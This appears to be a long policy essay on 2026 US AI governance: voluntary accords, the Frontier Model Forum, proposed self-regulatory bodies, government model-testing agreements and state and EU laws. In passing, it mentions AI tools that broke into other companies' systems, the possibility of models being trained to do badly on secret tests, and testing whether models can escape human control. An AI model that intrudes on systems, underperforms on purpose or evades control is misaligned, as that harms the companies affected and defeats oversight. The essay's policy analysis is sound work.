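| What each company agreed to do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up a team of its own staff to watch over model safety | 31 December 2026 |
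| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Make public a plan, with dates, for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Put minimum internal standards for the controls into effect | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene independent board members to check compliance | 31 January 2027 |

Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes the news site Semafor's view that the meeting "adds heft" to the agreement. This seems fair, because on 1 January anyone can ask a company whether it has hired an auditor, and the company will have to say yes or no. Nobody could ask such a simple question about the 2023 promise to empower safety teams.

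Hiring an auditor is much easier than passing an audit, however, and the companies have not agreed on a deadline for finishing any audit. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, adds that the new controls are meant to monitor how models behave in "critical areas", but that nobody has defined these areas. The companies will write the minimum standards themselves, so even a very low standard could meet the January deadline. There are no clear penalties for missing a deadline.

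The four commitments also do not specify what makes an auditor independent, which models it can examine or how much access it gets. They do not require a company to show the results to the public, to the Force or to the US AI testing center, which examines models under separate agreements. A company could therefore keep secret an auditor's finding that its controls do not work.

By the recommendations of Wang and colleagues, the accord is more precise than the 2023 pledges, at least since December. It also fits its signatories somewhat better, because five of the six are best known in AI for their own models, while the sixth, Nvidia, mainly sells chips. But it does little to let the public verify what the companies have done.

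### Did the promises lead to laws?

Supporters of voluntary commitments often say they lead to law, because companies adopt good practices early, regulators learn which ones work, and legislators then make those compulsory. As written, the 2023 pledges fit this description, since companies intended to keep them only until regulations arrived. The outcome differed in each round.

Three months after the first pledges, Biden signed an executive order on AI that was supposed to build on them. It included some mandatory requirements, but AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* classifies it as applying mainly to the government rather than the private sector. In January 2025 Trump told officials to end all of Biden's measures to regulate advanced AI, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. No one withdrew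 the pledges, so they outlasted the order, but they are voluntary and each company can drop its own at any time.

The Seoul commitments, in which companies promised to write safety frameworks, are the best evidence that voluntary pledges led to legal requirements. Under the European Union's AI Act, companies can show that they comply by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give regulators a safety framework. California requires large developers to publish one and can fine them up to $1 million each time they violate it. Legislators in both places could attach legal duties to these documents quickly because the documents already existed.

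If a state fines a company for breaking its own framework, the company has a reason to write a vague one. A framework that only says the company "may consider" a pause would be very hard to violate. Stelling and colleagues note that it is still unclear what would count as a violation in California. Such a law works better when it also sets minimum contents for the framework, as the European code does.

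It is too early to know what will follow the 2026 accord, and the people who signed or promoted it already disagree about what it was for. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called it a start. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, treated the work as finished, and writes that the accord made self-regulation Washington's official response to the accidents. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between companies would reduce the risks.

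Congress was unlikely to pass an AI law in the short term. Trump opposed federal legislation. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that rapid technological change had made an earlier congressional plan for AI obsolete, and that consensus was hard to reach. An AI bill also failed in the Senate on the day of the accord.

The events of 2026 complicate the argument that private ownership holds back binding rules. In 2023, the need for companies' consent was a good explanation for why the government settled for promises. By September 2026, several of the companies were asking for a slowdown and OpenAI had proposed a federal law, while the president and much of Congress were unwilling to act. The companies might well have fought any particular bill, and it is easy to support regulation that nobody expects to pass. Private ownership could also matter indirectly, if politicians fear that a strict law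 would hurt the investment boom. But the government chose a voluntary accord when the industry's resistance to law seemed weaker than before, and Europe and California had already passed binding laws that covered the same privately owned companies.

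## The Frontier Model Forum and plans for an AI self-regulatory organisation

Five days after the White House announced the first AI pledges in July 2023, four of the signatories (Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) founded the Frontier Model Forum. The industry body promised to develop better tests for frontier models (Frontier Model Forum, 2023). Amazon and Meta joined later. Meserole (2026), the Forum's executive director, listed the same six members in testimony to a congressional subcommittee in June 2026. Nvidia and xAI, which signed the September 2026 accord, were not on the list.

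### What the Forum can and cannot do

The Forum is a non-profit funded by its members. According to its *Membership* page, an applicant must show that it can build or deploy frontier models at scale. It must also publicly acknowledge that these models pose risks, publish guidelines for dealing with them, and have a safety review that could delay or suspend a release. New members commit to at least three years of financial support.

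In March 2025 all the members signed an agreement on sharing safety information, which the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes as voluntary. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* page lists what it covers:

- flaws in models, including jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards
- threats, such as hackers trying to steal or tamper with a model
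- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with chemical or biological weapons

The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reports that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety methods. In a May issue brief, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) added that developers can also brief the government voluntarily, and asked for clearer legal protection for companies that share information. In November it proposed a scale for rating jailbreaks, modelled on the one security experts use for software flaws. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reports that the scale rates a jailbreak by how much it adds to what an attacker can do, its scope and its ease of use.

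Sharing this information is useful because a jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on others. But the Forum announced its information-sharing agreement without publishing the text, so outsiders can't tell what members have to share. Its published rules give it no power to inspect or fine members, or to stop them from releasing a model. Unlike INPO, the Forum has no regulator to act on its warnings, and a developer that doesn't join loses little except access to the shared information.

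### The plan for an AI version of FINRA

In 2026 several people proposed a stronger body, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private organisation that polices American stockbrokers, who fund it and in practice have to be members. It writes rules, inspects its members, and can fine or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises it.

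In April, *Adapting Financial Regulation’s Institutional Model for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) suggested copying this arrangement, and Google published its own version in June. On 14 July Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called for a body funded by industry and supervised by the federal government. Companies would submit models for testing up to 30 days before release. Taking part would be voluntary at first and later a condition of releasing a model in the United States.

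Within days, news broke that the government was considering something similar. According to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC. Trump's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, was reviewing the plan, but Trump had not yet seen it.

The companies had a practical reason to want a regulator. In June Anthropic had temporarily disabled two models after the government imposed export controls, and OpenAI had significantly changed one of its own at the government's request. Both companies considered these actions excessive. A body with written rules would at least be more predictable. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, who rarely agree, praised Hassabis's proposal.

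Officials then drafted an executive order to create the new body, but it had stalled by late August (The Information, *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*). *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) attributes the delay to a lack of support inside the administration. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李), a Chinese account of The Information's reporting, cites public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. It adds that the White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government became further involved.

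Both explanations may be right, and the second gives some support to the argument that private ownership holds back binding rules. Three leading developers wanted federal supervision, but opposition from the heads of two other companies may have been enough to stop it. A plant manager at Hanford could not have blocked the Atomic Energy Commission in this way.

### An industry authority without the government

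On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Later that month, reports named it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which the three companies hoped to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. It would have no government oversight, and would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting accidents, and certify outside auditors. The companies had not decided what it could do to a member that broke the rules, or whether it should test models itself.

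They did not expect to evaluate Meta or many open-model developers in the first round. 李 reports a worry that the new standards could shut out competitors, especially open-model developers who had no part in writing them. Someone who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum also doubted that another organisation would solve much, because companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public concern by founding a new one.

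The September accord, which encourages companies to set standards together, and the task force that followed it improved the authority's prospects. Vinh Nguyen, a former AI chief at the National Security Agency, wrote in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* that Jay Clayton, who chairs the task force, would probably let the companies go ahead with it. Clayton supervised FINRA when he chaired the SEC. Nguyen expected the task force to offer voluntary guidance and to consider whether the government needed stronger powers over the new body. He also wanted banks, hospitals and public-interest groups to have a formal role in the body and a right to take objections to a government overseer.

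The authority could fill a gap in the accord by deciding what outside auditors should check, but it would still be a voluntary body that writes standards for its founders.

### How a supervised body would work

Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, describes what a body with binding authority would look like:

1. Any company with a model trained using at least 10^26 calculations would have to join. Only a handful of models are that large. The supervising agency would set the threshold, because existing members might draw it to suit themselves.
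2. The organisation's technical staff would write the rules and its board would approve them, but no rule would take effect until the agency agreed. The agency could also ask for a rule by a deadline, and write its own if the organisation failed to produce a good one.
3. Separate enforcement staff would examine how a company chooses data, trains its models and monitors them after release. A model would have to pass safety tests before anyone used it, even inside the company.
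4. The organisation would try to settle most violations by agreeing on a fix, and could order extra tests or closer monitoring. The agency would deal with the worst cases, by suspending a model or imposing a large fine.
5. A company could appeal to the organisation's board, then to the agency and finally to a federal court.

Board members with no ties to the industry would outnumber the industry's representatives by two or three. FINRA's board has 12 public members and 10 from the industry. Thomas proposes funding the organisation by charging companies that sell computing power, and they would pass the cost on to their customers.

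Thomas argues that Congress could in theory give an ordinary agency the same advantages but never does. Good AI engineers cost about $1 million a year, far more than the government pays. Congress let the Atomic Energy Commission pay above civil service rates, but even that upset some senators, so it would be hard to persuade Congress to pay civil servants $1 million a year.

Bessent's plan reportedly gives the supervising role to the SEC. Thomas would prefer to build a new supervisor from the part of the US AI testing center that examines models before release, because the SEC knows how to oversee private regulators but can't test whether a model can help with hacking or biological weapons.

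A full self-regulatory organisation would need an Act of Congress, but Thomas thinks the president could start a weaker one immediately. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements between companies and protect the participants from antitrust suits. The government could then refuse to buy AI from companies that ignored the resulting standards.

| Part of the plan | With a new Act of Congress | Without one |
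|---|---|---|
| Membership | compulsory for frontier AI developers | voluntary, with government contracts as an incentive |
| Rules | binding once the agency approves them | guidelines that the US AI testing center approves |
| Examinations | a legal duty to open models and records | whatever access companies agree to give |
| Fines and suspensions | enforceable, with appeals to the agency and the courts | only penalties that members accept by contract |
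| Protection from antitrust law | a lasting exception for work on safety | protection for an agreement the president sponsors |

Rivals that agree to delay their products look like a cartel, even if their reasons are good. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked its contributors whether existing law could already distinguish genuine safety cooperation from collusion. The law probably can when companies exchange warnings about jailbreaks, which the Forum's members arranged to do without an exemption. An agreement to slow releases would carry much more legal risk.

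### Can the companies pay for their own inspector?

A regulator may go easy on the companies that fund it. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, July 2026) compares the proposed organisation to credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the companies whose debt they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. A majority of public members on the board may not solve this problem, because those members can acquire conflicts of interest over time.

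Under one proposal, people without AI industry funding would define what counts as safe, companies would pay for shared testing equipment, and institutions with a record of public service, such as the research organisation RAND, would run the tests. Companies would also have to promise money and access to their models together, including unreleased models, so that they could not quietly withdraw either.

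Thomas's charge on computing power is another answer, but only a partial one. It would make the regulator less dependent on any single developer, but Amazon, Google and Microsoft are among the biggest sellers of computing power and all belong to the Frontier Model Forum. Nguyen and colleagues, however, do not identify who would provide the neutral money in their own plan. If Congress provided it, the standards would depend on annual budgets, a dependence Thomas wanted to avoid.

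They also point out that nobody yet knows how to reliably measure a frontier model's safety. Tests quickly become too easy, and a model can change after passing one. They would therefore certify a company's procedures and its continuous monitoring, and admit that early results are provisional. This uncertainty is a good reason to make modest claims, but a weak reason to wait, because the Atomic Energy Commission also had to license reactors before engineers knew enough to write general standards.

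### Lessons from finance

Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, an article for the Roosevelt Institute, accepts a narrow role for self-regulatory organisations but says they cannot replace public oversight. The history of FINRA offers some support. Congress first allowed brokers to form such bodies in 1938, but according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026), most brokers did not have to join one until 1983. Membership of an AI body that starts as voluntary could also stay voluntary for a long time.

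Supporters can reply that a supervised organisation adds to public oversight, since a federal agency approves its rules and can punish it for failing to enforce them. They also doubt that an ordinary agency would be more independent. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president can dismiss the heads of almost every federal agency at will. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, concludes that any federal AI regulator would answer to the White House. Thomas therefore relies on the organisation's board, whose members the president could not fire. This protects the people who write the rules, but the president could still block the rules through the agency that must approve them.

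In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) still call for Congress to create an expert agency. They argue that the government has relied for decades on laws written for other industries, and that each new workaround makes later regulation harder. Court rulings on agencies' independence don't solve this problem, because even a regulator that follows the president's wishes needs suitable laws to enforce.

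Gadinis prefers the example of accounting. In 1973 the profession set up its own international committee to write standards. The SEC refused to recognise the standards until the committee changed, and in 2001 it was replaced by a board whose full-time members had to give up their ties to firms. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the board's standards. The AI companies' new authority might develop in the same way if the government withheld recognition until the authority became independent. But accounting took 28 years to get an independent board, and the AI companies were talking about risks they expected within a few years.

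### How much power can Congress give away?

Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, sees a serious case for relying on private experts. In an abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026), he notes that the government knows less about AI than developers do and regulates too slowly to keep up. Other countries might also trust an independent body more than an American agency.

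Frazier (2026) warns in *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI* that Congress cannot simply hand coercive power to a private organisation. Courts allow private bodies to help regulate an industry if public officials have the final say. In a preliminary ruling in 2024, a federal appeals court found that FINRA probably could not expel a brokerage firm before the SEC had reviewed the case. Expelling an AI developer or blocking its model before government review would raise the same problem, and could cost the developer billions of dollars.

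If officials review every important decision, a self-regulatory organisation loses much of the speed that was supposed to justify it. Frazier shows this happening in finance. William O. Douglas, who later dissented in the Fermi reactor case, chaired the SEC in the 1930s and said the government would keep a shotgun "behind the door" while stock exchanges governed themselves. In 1975 Congress gave the SEC much more power over the exchanges' rules and disciplinary decisions.

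Frazier proposes several smaller organisations, each under an agency with expertise in its subject. One for hacking risks might answer to the federal cybersecurity agency, and one for biological risks to the health department. The organisations could test models and write standards, while the government would keep the power to punish companies or stop a release. Fixed deadlines for official review would limit delays.

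Thomas's plan already meets much of this objection, because it requires federal approval of every rule and leaves the most serious penalties to the agency. Challenging the whole system would also be difficult, though challenging individual decisions would be easier. In *Bill Walmsley v. FTC* (2024), a case about a private authority that regulates horse racing, another appeals court noted that someone challenging an entire law must show that it could never be applied validly.

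The remaining disagreement is mostly over whether to have one organisation or several. Several organisations would develop more specialised knowledge, but the same model can help with both hacking and biology, so its developer might need approval from each. It is also unclear which existing agency would oversee tests of whether a model can escape human control.

### A mutual insurer

Dattani and two co-authors propose a mutual insurer that would make AI companies share the cost of each other's accidents. They doubt that lawsuits alone can make the companies manage their risks. Courts are slow and lack expertise, and lawyers settle most cases without experts finding out what went wrong.

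The companies could probably start a mutual insurer without a new federal law, which is the main advantage of a mutual over an AI version of FINRA. Setting premiums would be hard with so few accidents to learn from, though inspections could help, as INPO's grades help the nuclear industry's insurer.

A very large disaster is harder to insure, because half a dozen companies with similar products cannot spread the risk very far and one accident could exhaust their pool. A mutual insurer for AI could still be worthwhile if it covered smaller losses and gave members enough at stake to watch each other, but any government guarantee for larger losses would need an Act of Congress, as it did for nuclear reactors.

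The insurer would also need access to the models. According to Nguyen and colleagues, companies give outside evaluators access at their own discretion, one release at a time and under confidentiality agreements. A mutual insurer could require wider access as a condition of cover, but only from companies that wanted the insurance.

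## Testing agreements between AI companies and the US government

Like the proposed mutual insurer, the US government can examine an unreleased AI model only if the developer allows it. Since 2024, the government has relied on testing agreements between AI companies and the US AI testing center, a small unit of the Commerce Department. The center opened as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) since autumn 2026.

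### Five companies sign

Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first agreements in August 2024 with the U.S. AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each company promised access to its major new models before and after their release. The institute and the companies would also study how to measure and reduce the models' risks. Jackson (2024) notes in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that the agreements are not legally binding.

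These agreements gave some substance to the 2023 pledge on outside testing, since two of the companies now had a government tester.

Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. By then the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Amazon and Meta had signed the 2023 pledges but were not in either announcement, and they were not required to join.

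The center also renegotiated its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, as MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI* reports. The 2024 announcement was mainly about safety research, while the one in 2026 focused mainly on national security, and its aims included helping the government understand international competition in AI.

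### How a test works

The two announcements describe a process that runs roughly like this:

1. The company gives the center a major new model, usually before release. The announcements set no minimum time for testing.
2. The company often supplies a version with some or all of its safeguards removed. A model may refuse to help with a cyberattack that it could carry out, and the testers want to know what it could do for someone who got past the refusal.
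3. The center tests for abilities that matter to national security. Experts from other agencies can take part, and some of the testing can happen on classified systems.
4. The center gives the company feedback. Other agencies contribute through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts that the center convenes.
5. The company decides what to change and when to release the model.

Neither announcement includes a promise to publish a report, but the center published some early results. In December 2024, it and its British counterpart released a joint report on OpenAI's o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. Before o1's release, they had tested it on hacking, biology, and software and AI development, and compared it with older models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

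In the hacking test, o1 solved 45 percent of 40 public exercises, compared with 35 percent for the best older model. It also solved three cryptography exercises that none of the other models solved. In another test, the models tried to improve machine learning systems, and a score of 100 percent meant matching the best human improvement. The best older model scored 49 percent and o1 scored 48 percent.

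So o1 was somewhat better at hacking than its predecessors but no better at this kind of AI research. That was useful for OpenAI and both governments to know. But the testers had not set a level at which a model would be too dangerous to release, so a score of 45 percent was neither a pass nor a fail. The report also came out 13 days after OpenAI released the model, too late for outsiders to use it to argue for a delay.

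A reactor could not run until the Atomic Energy Commission had finished reviewing it, but a company can release a model before the center has finished testing it. The company can also ignore the center's findings or refuse to hand over its next model, and the announcements mention no penalty for either. The center could still test the model after release, as any customer can, but the public would already be using it while the center looked for dangers.

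The government can also pressure a company in other ways, such as through the export controls that affected Anthropic in June 2026. A company might cooperate with the center partly to avoid such pressure. But the center does not control exports, and no published rule specifies which test results would lead to export controls.

### The White House framework of August 2026

Trump created a second route to testing on 2 June 2026 with an executive order, Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework for models with advanced hacking abilities. The framework was to work as follows:

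1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is working on is a "covered frontier model".
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's electronic spying agency, decides. The decision rests on classified tests of the model's hacking ability.
3. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" get it.
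4. The developer and the government choose these partners together. Early access is meant to help protect critical infrastructure, such as power grids and hospitals, before attackers can use the model.

The 30 days are a maximum, so a developer that gave the government only two days would still comply with the order. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* reports that a draft in May had allowed up to 90 days. Before that draft, some officials had compared the plan to the Food and Drug Administration, which must approve a new drug before a company can sell it. The draft and the final order both ruled this out, because neither authorises a compulsory licence or any other permission to release a model. Congress could still pass a licensing law.

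Only hacking ability determines whether a model is covered. A model that was poor at hacking but good at designing dangerous biological viruses would fall outside the framework, and the government would have to discover that ability through the center's own agreements. The order put the Treasury, the Defense Department and the Department of Homeland Security in charge of the framework and required them to consult the Commerce Department, but it did not mention the center.

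| | Agreements of August 2024 | Agreements of May 2026 | Framework of August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Anthropic and OpenAI | Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI | developers that choose to |
| Main purpose | safety research and testing | national security testing | testing for hacking ability |
| Access before release | yes, for no stated period | yes, for no stated period | up to 30 days before trusted partners |
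| Who decides which models count | no rule announced beyond "major new models" | no rule announced | the director of the NSA |
| Power to stop a release | none | none | none |

Officials finished the framework on time. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that the White House met the companies on 4 August and that those present agreed to the arrangement. The companies had good reason to cooperate that week. Rozen's *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed only days earlier that their AI tools had broken into other companies' systems.

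The public has not seen what the companies agreed to. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported on the day of the meeting that the White House had no plans to publish the framework. The framework was still unpublished by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the records and reached an agreement with the administration that month. The White House's cyber office later declined to hand over key documents anyway, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

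Some of this secrecy is reasonable, because developers who could see the exact hacking tests could train a model to do well or badly on them. But the government could keep the tests secret and still publish the rules on who can take part, who sees the results and how it chooses trusted partners. Being chosen may be worth a lot of money, since those partners get the most powerful models before their competitors do.

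Deciding whether to opt in is awkward for small developers. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* points out that a company the White House had not briefed would face a complicated choice. It would have to decide without having read the rules.

Refusing may also be risky. Mondaq's *New executive order sets voluntary framework for AI oversight and cybersecurity* suggests that taking part may be close to mandatory in practice, because a company that stays out could attract national security scrutiny and damage its reputation. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, similarly describes the order as voluntary in form but notes how much machinery it sets up, including the NSA's classified tests.

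If these lawyers are right, the framework has some of the force of a licence without a licence's protections. Unions could challenge the Fermi reactor because the AEC had to issue a permit and defend it. The framework involves no permit to challenge, and the order expressly gives nobody rights they can enforce in court. Coleman (2026), in *Coleman’s AI Policy Update (August 3–7, 2026)*, calls this arrangement an "ad-hoc review regime" and thinks the public knows too little to have an informed opinion of it.

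### The center in November 2026

While the White House was building its framework, the center was short of money. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that the center receives $10 million a year. Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer costs $1 million a year, so the whole budget would pay for ten.

The center also has no permanent head. The Commerce Department hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and since then the head of NIST has run the center as acting director. Other staff have left.

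The center has also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform. In August, members of Congress began asking why. INPO kept its reports secret so that plant staff would speak candidly, and the center could make a similar argument about AI companies. But INPO, unlike the center, worked alongside a public regulator.

In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, described a plan for three of the center's senior officials to report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the plan to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Two former officials told the Associated Press that by November the White House had asked the center's officials to report to it informally.

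Critics fear that the White House could alter or play down the center's findings to please the AI industry. Others think being closer to Trump could bring the center more attention and perhaps more money. Both could happen. Kratsios and Cairncross can act on a worrying result much faster than a junior unit of the Commerce Department could. But Cairncross runs the office that refused to release the documents about the testing framework, so the move is unlikely to make the center more open.

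Five of the biggest developers had agreed to let the center test their models, and OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the center more money and support. The center's problems are therefore hard to blame on resistance from the companies.

### Britain's institute tests the same companies

Britain's AI Security Institute worked with the center on the o1 tests. The British government does not own the leading AI companies either, so comparing the two bodies helps separate the effects of private development from those of American politics.

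The British institute's budget is about eight times the center's, and the US economy is roughly eight times the size of Britain's. As a share of GDP, Britain therefore spends around 60 times as much on its institute as the US spends on the center. The institute was still publishing in October 2026, when it issued technical guidance on gaps in the training and evaluation of frontier models (Daws 2026, *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps*).

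Private companies develop AI in both countries, so private development cannot directly explain these differences. The US government could fund the center properly, appoint a director and publish test results without asking any company to give up control of its models. Trade secrets are also a weak excuse for withholding results, since the British institute has to protect companies' secrets too.

Private development better explains what the two bodies have in common. Both need a company's cooperation to examine a model before release, and neither can stop the release if the results are bad. The British institute can run more tests because it has a bigger budget, but the company still decides whether to release the model.

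Two countries are too few to settle the question. Most of the leading developers are also American, and the US economy depends much more on their investment, so American politicians may have more to lose from a tough, well-funded tester. In that case, private development could be weakening the center indirectly. This seems less likely to explain the center's small budget than to explain a refusal to pass a strict law, because more funding for voluntary tests would cost the companies very little.

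### The case for agreements

Agreements are often quicker to set up than laws, though not always by much. The center signed its first two agreements about ten months after the Biden executive order that led to its creation, roughly as long as Congress took to pass the Atomic Energy Act. The later steps were faster. Three more companies signed in 2026 without a vote in Congress, and the White House framework took two months.

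The testers also get better access than they might under a badly written law. Companies have given the center unreleased models with their safeguards removed, which lets it look for dangers that an ordinary user would never see. A law could require this, but legislators would have to know what to ask for. A company that resented the law might hand over only what it required and leave the testers to work out the rest.

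Agreements can also change as the technology does. NIST writes that the May 2026 agreements were drafted to allow a rapid response to new developments in AI. If models acquire an unexpected dangerous ability, the center can ask to test for it the same week. By contrast, Congress took eight years to rewrite the Atomic Energy Act so that companies could own reactors.

These are good reasons to start with agreements, especially while researchers are still learning how to test models, but weaker reasons to rely on agreements alone. The companies most willing to sign are probably those that would have tested their models carefully anyway, and the government learns least about the developers that don't sign. An administration that can renegotiate an agreement to add new tests can also drop old ones.

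### Access without ownership

An AI company can decline to show the center a model and still sell it to the public immediately. The AEC, by contrast, could inspect its plants without consent, and its contractors could not sell the plutonium elsewhere.

Ownership gave the AEC less of an advantage in expertise, because the agency depended heavily on contractors such as General Electric to understand its own plants. The center has the same problem, because the people who know a frontier model best work for its developer. It also has a much smaller budget than the AEC had.

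The government also tests privately made cars without owning the factories. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crash-tests cars, publishes the results and sets national safety standards. Its job is easier in one respect, because it can buy cars from dealers. The center cannot buy an unreleased AI model with its safeguards removed, so it needs either the company's consent or a law that requires access.

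The center's dependence on each administration also has more to do with law than with ownership. The center grew out of an executive order, and its agreements changed when the president did. An act of Congress established the AEC and required it to keep a congressional committee informed, whereas members of Congress had to ask the center why its reports had stopped. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, also established by statute, can enter reactors it has never owned. Congress could give the center similar powers without buying an AI company, and some members have proposed bills to make testing mandatory.

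## Binding laws for private AI developers

California, New York and the European Union have passed laws that bind AI companies without taking ownership of them. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act that December. The EU's AI Act, a much broader law from 2024, has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. It covers any company that offers such a model in the EU, including American developers.

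| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | AI Act (European Union) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| Who is covered | developers of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | largely the same companies | all providers of general-purpose models, with extra duties above 10^25 calculations |
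| Main duties | publish a safety framework and follow it | publish a safety framework and follow it | document models; test the most powerful ones and reduce their risks |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | "without undue delay" |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
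| Enforcer | attorney general | attorney general, with a new office in the financial regulator | European Commission |

### What SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident. For example, the model might help someone make a biological weapon, or might itself carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

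A large developer must publish a framework for managing these risks and explain any important change to it within 30 days. With each new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators took part. It must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using its models inside the company. These internal-use summaries matter because a model can do damage before its developer sells it, as several did during tests in 2026.

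California's SB 53 also prohibits companies from punishing safety staff who report a serious danger to the authorities. But it doesn't require a model to pass a test, and a company can publish its risk summary on the day of release. The state can fine a company for ignoring its own framework or misleading the public. Unlike the Atomic Energy Commission, which could block a private reactor, the state has no power under SB 53 to block a model's release.

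### The stronger versions

Both states' legislatures passed stricter rules than those that became law. According to the law firm Goodwin (2025), SB 53 followed SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in 2024 and Newsom vetoed. SB 1047 would have barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. New York's legislature passed a similar ban in June 2025, but Hochul had it removed as a condition of signing the RAISE Act.

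Amendments also weakened SB 53 as it moved through the legislature. According to a California Assembly analysis, they cut the maximum penalty from $10 million, exempted misleading statements made in good faith, and limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm.

These changes give the ownership argument some support. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, and California depends heavily on technology companies for jobs and tax revenue. Private ownership may make a strong binding law harder to pass without preventing a government from passing one at all. But Newsom said he vetoed SB 1047 because it covered models based on their size and cost, without considering whether they were used in risky settings.

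### Europe's stronger powers

The European law goes further than either state's. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of California's threshold, poses a "systemic risk". The developer must test the model, including by attacking it as an adversary would, and must reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The European Commission can demand documents and access to the model. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market.

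A company can still release a model without waiting for the Commission's approval, so this is not a licence. But the Commission can take a model off the market, which gives it far more power than a regulator that can only fine the developer. The maximum fine is also much higher in Europe. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, it is at least 3 percent of that revenue, compared with 0.2 percent per violation in California.

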